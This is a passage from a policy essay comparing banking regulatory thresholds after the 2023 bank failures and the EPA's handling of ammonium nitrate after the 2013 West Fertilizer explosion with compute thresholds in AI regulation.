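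Other bank regulators have also proposed raising their thresholds. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its own stricter standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to PolicyRisk's *Bank Rules Loosen Up* (2025). In June 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed doubling its threshold for winding-up plans to $100 billion (Dodd Frank Update, *FDIC issues NPR revising resolution requirements for large regional banks*, 2026).

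Bowman has also commissioned a new review of the 2023 failures from an outside firm, Starling. In a July letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren called the review potentially wasteful because there were already three official reviews, two of which partly blamed the lighter rules. She also cited reports that Starling wanted until January 2027 to finish. If it takes that long, the Fed could raise its thresholds before the review is complete.

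The rules stayed light partly because the people who wanted new ones left office before the rules could be written. The finding that supervisors had performed badly also gave opponents a respectable reason to leave the thresholds alone. Barr hoped to use the Fed's discretion to tighten the rules, but Bowman can use it to loosen them. An AI threshold that regulators could raise or lower would carry the same risk.

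### West Fertilizer

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company's storage and distribution site in the town of West, Texas, heated a store of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. About 30 tons of it exploded, according to the Chemical Safety Board (2016), the federal body that investigates chemical accidents. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people, and damaged more than 150 buildings beyond the site.

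The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs an accident-prevention programme under the Clean Air Act. The programme requires any site that holds more than a set quantity of a listed substance to assess the dangers, take precautions and plan for emergencies. Ammonium nitrate wasn't on the list. The company was in the programme because it also stored anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that was listed, but its duties under the programme applied only to the ammonia.

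The substance that exploded was not on the list, so strictly speaking this was not a case of falling below a threshold. Lowering the threshold quantities for listed substances would have made no difference, because officials would first have had to add the substance to the list.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which has its own programme for dangerous chemicals, had considered adding ammonium nitrate to it in the late 1990s but shelved the idea in 2001. In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board asked both agencies to cover chemicals of this kind, according to In These Times' *Even After 2013 Texas Fertilizer Explosion, Hundreds of Communities Still at Risk*.

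*West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the Chemical Safety Board's final report on the disaster, criticised weak regulation and recommended that the EPA add fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate to its list. The board can only recommend changes, so the decision was the EPA's. Feedstuffs reported that a trade group for farm suppliers objected, arguing that the programme exists to deal with toxic substances released into the air. That was only partly right, because the list also includes flammable substances. But ammonium nitrate isn't flammable in itself. It feeds other fires and can explode when heated, so it did fit awkwardly into the programme.

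President Obama had ordered a review of chemical safety in August 2013 in response to the explosion, and the EPA's January 2017 rule came out of that order. It changed the precautions, emergency coordination and public information required of sites already in the programme, and left ammonium nitrate off the list. The EPA told the board that it planned no immediate action on the recommendation, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*. Later rules changed direction with each administration:

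| EPA action | Effect on sites already covered | Ammonium nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 rule | Stricter duties | Not added |
| December 2019 rule | Repealed several major parts of the 2017 rule | Not added |
| March 2024 rule | Stricter duties again | Not added |
| February 2026 proposal | Lighter duties | No plan to add it |

The EPA came closest to adding ammonium nitrate in February 2023, when it told the Chemical Safety Board that it intended to evaluate doing so in a future action, according to the board's *Status Change Summary* (2023). The board upgraded the EPA's response to acceptable the next month. The 2024 rule did not add the substance. According to the EPA's summary of its 2026 proposal, published by the Office of Management and Budget, the changes wouldn't address accidental releases of unlisted substances. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant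 Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the plan as a proposal. There is no sign that the EPA has added ammonium nitrate since.

Officials therefore kept the list and concentrated on the duties of sites it already covered. Doubt over the cause of the fire helped opponents of new rules. In May 2016 federal arson investigators announced that somebody had set the fire deliberately, though nobody has been charged. Industry groups cited that announcement when they asked the EPA to reconsider its 2017 rule, because an accident-prevention programme looks like the wrong response to a crime.

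Texas also tightened its oversight of ammonium nitrate, supplementing the federal list. The Texas Tribune reported that the Chemical Safety Board called the state's efforts "not entirely adequate".

Listing ammonium nitrate might not have been enough. A separate Department of Homeland Security programme to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists did list it, but West Fertilizer hadn't registered its stock.

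### How far the comparison goes

Both regimes were in force before the disasters, which probably explains a good deal. An existing bank threshold or chemical list stays unchanged until someone wins a vote or completes a long rule-making process. The United States has no federal compute-trigger statute, so delay in Congress would leave it without a federal trigger. The comparison works better for the European Union and for California, New York and Illinois, where thresholds are already law.

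The FRONTIER Act would give Congress something to keep if it passed, but its regulators could raise the threshold, not lower it. By contrast, Barr had the power to tighten the rules for banks above $100 billion, but he ran out of time to use it.

A compute threshold would also be easier to criticize than an asset threshold. A bank's assets are a fairly direct measure of how much damage its failure could do, and few people concluded from Silicon Valley Bank's collapse that regulators should stop sorting banks by size. Training compute is a cruder guide to what a model can do, so after a deadly attack with a small model, critics would have a stronger case that the threshold measured the wrong thing.

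Bank regulators have a reason to raise a dollar threshold occasionally, because inflation can push a bank over it without making the bank any more important. AI regulators have a similar reason, because compute budgets are growing. But better training methods also make small models more capable each year, and nothing comparable makes a $50 billion bank more dangerous. If AI regulators copied the Fed's idea of automatic increases, they would account for growing compute budgets but ignore the growing capability of small models.

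The West case is in one way more discouraging for extending an AI law to smaller models. The EPA didn't add ammonium nitrate to its rules, although doing so would have affected only the sites that stored it. A compute threshold low enough to catch dangerous small models would also catch many harmless ones. However, 15 deaths in a small town put limited pressure on Washington, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers had less to be angry about because the government protected all its depositors. An AI attack that killed hundreds of people would create more political pressure than either.

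These two cases were chosen because they resemble a small-model disaster, so they can't show how often officials leave a threshold alone, and the history of banking law contains a large exception. Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG were at the centre of the 2008 crisis, and both were outside the Fed's supervision of banks. Congress responded in 2010 by creating the $50 billion threshold and a council that could place nonbank financial companies under the Fed's supervision.
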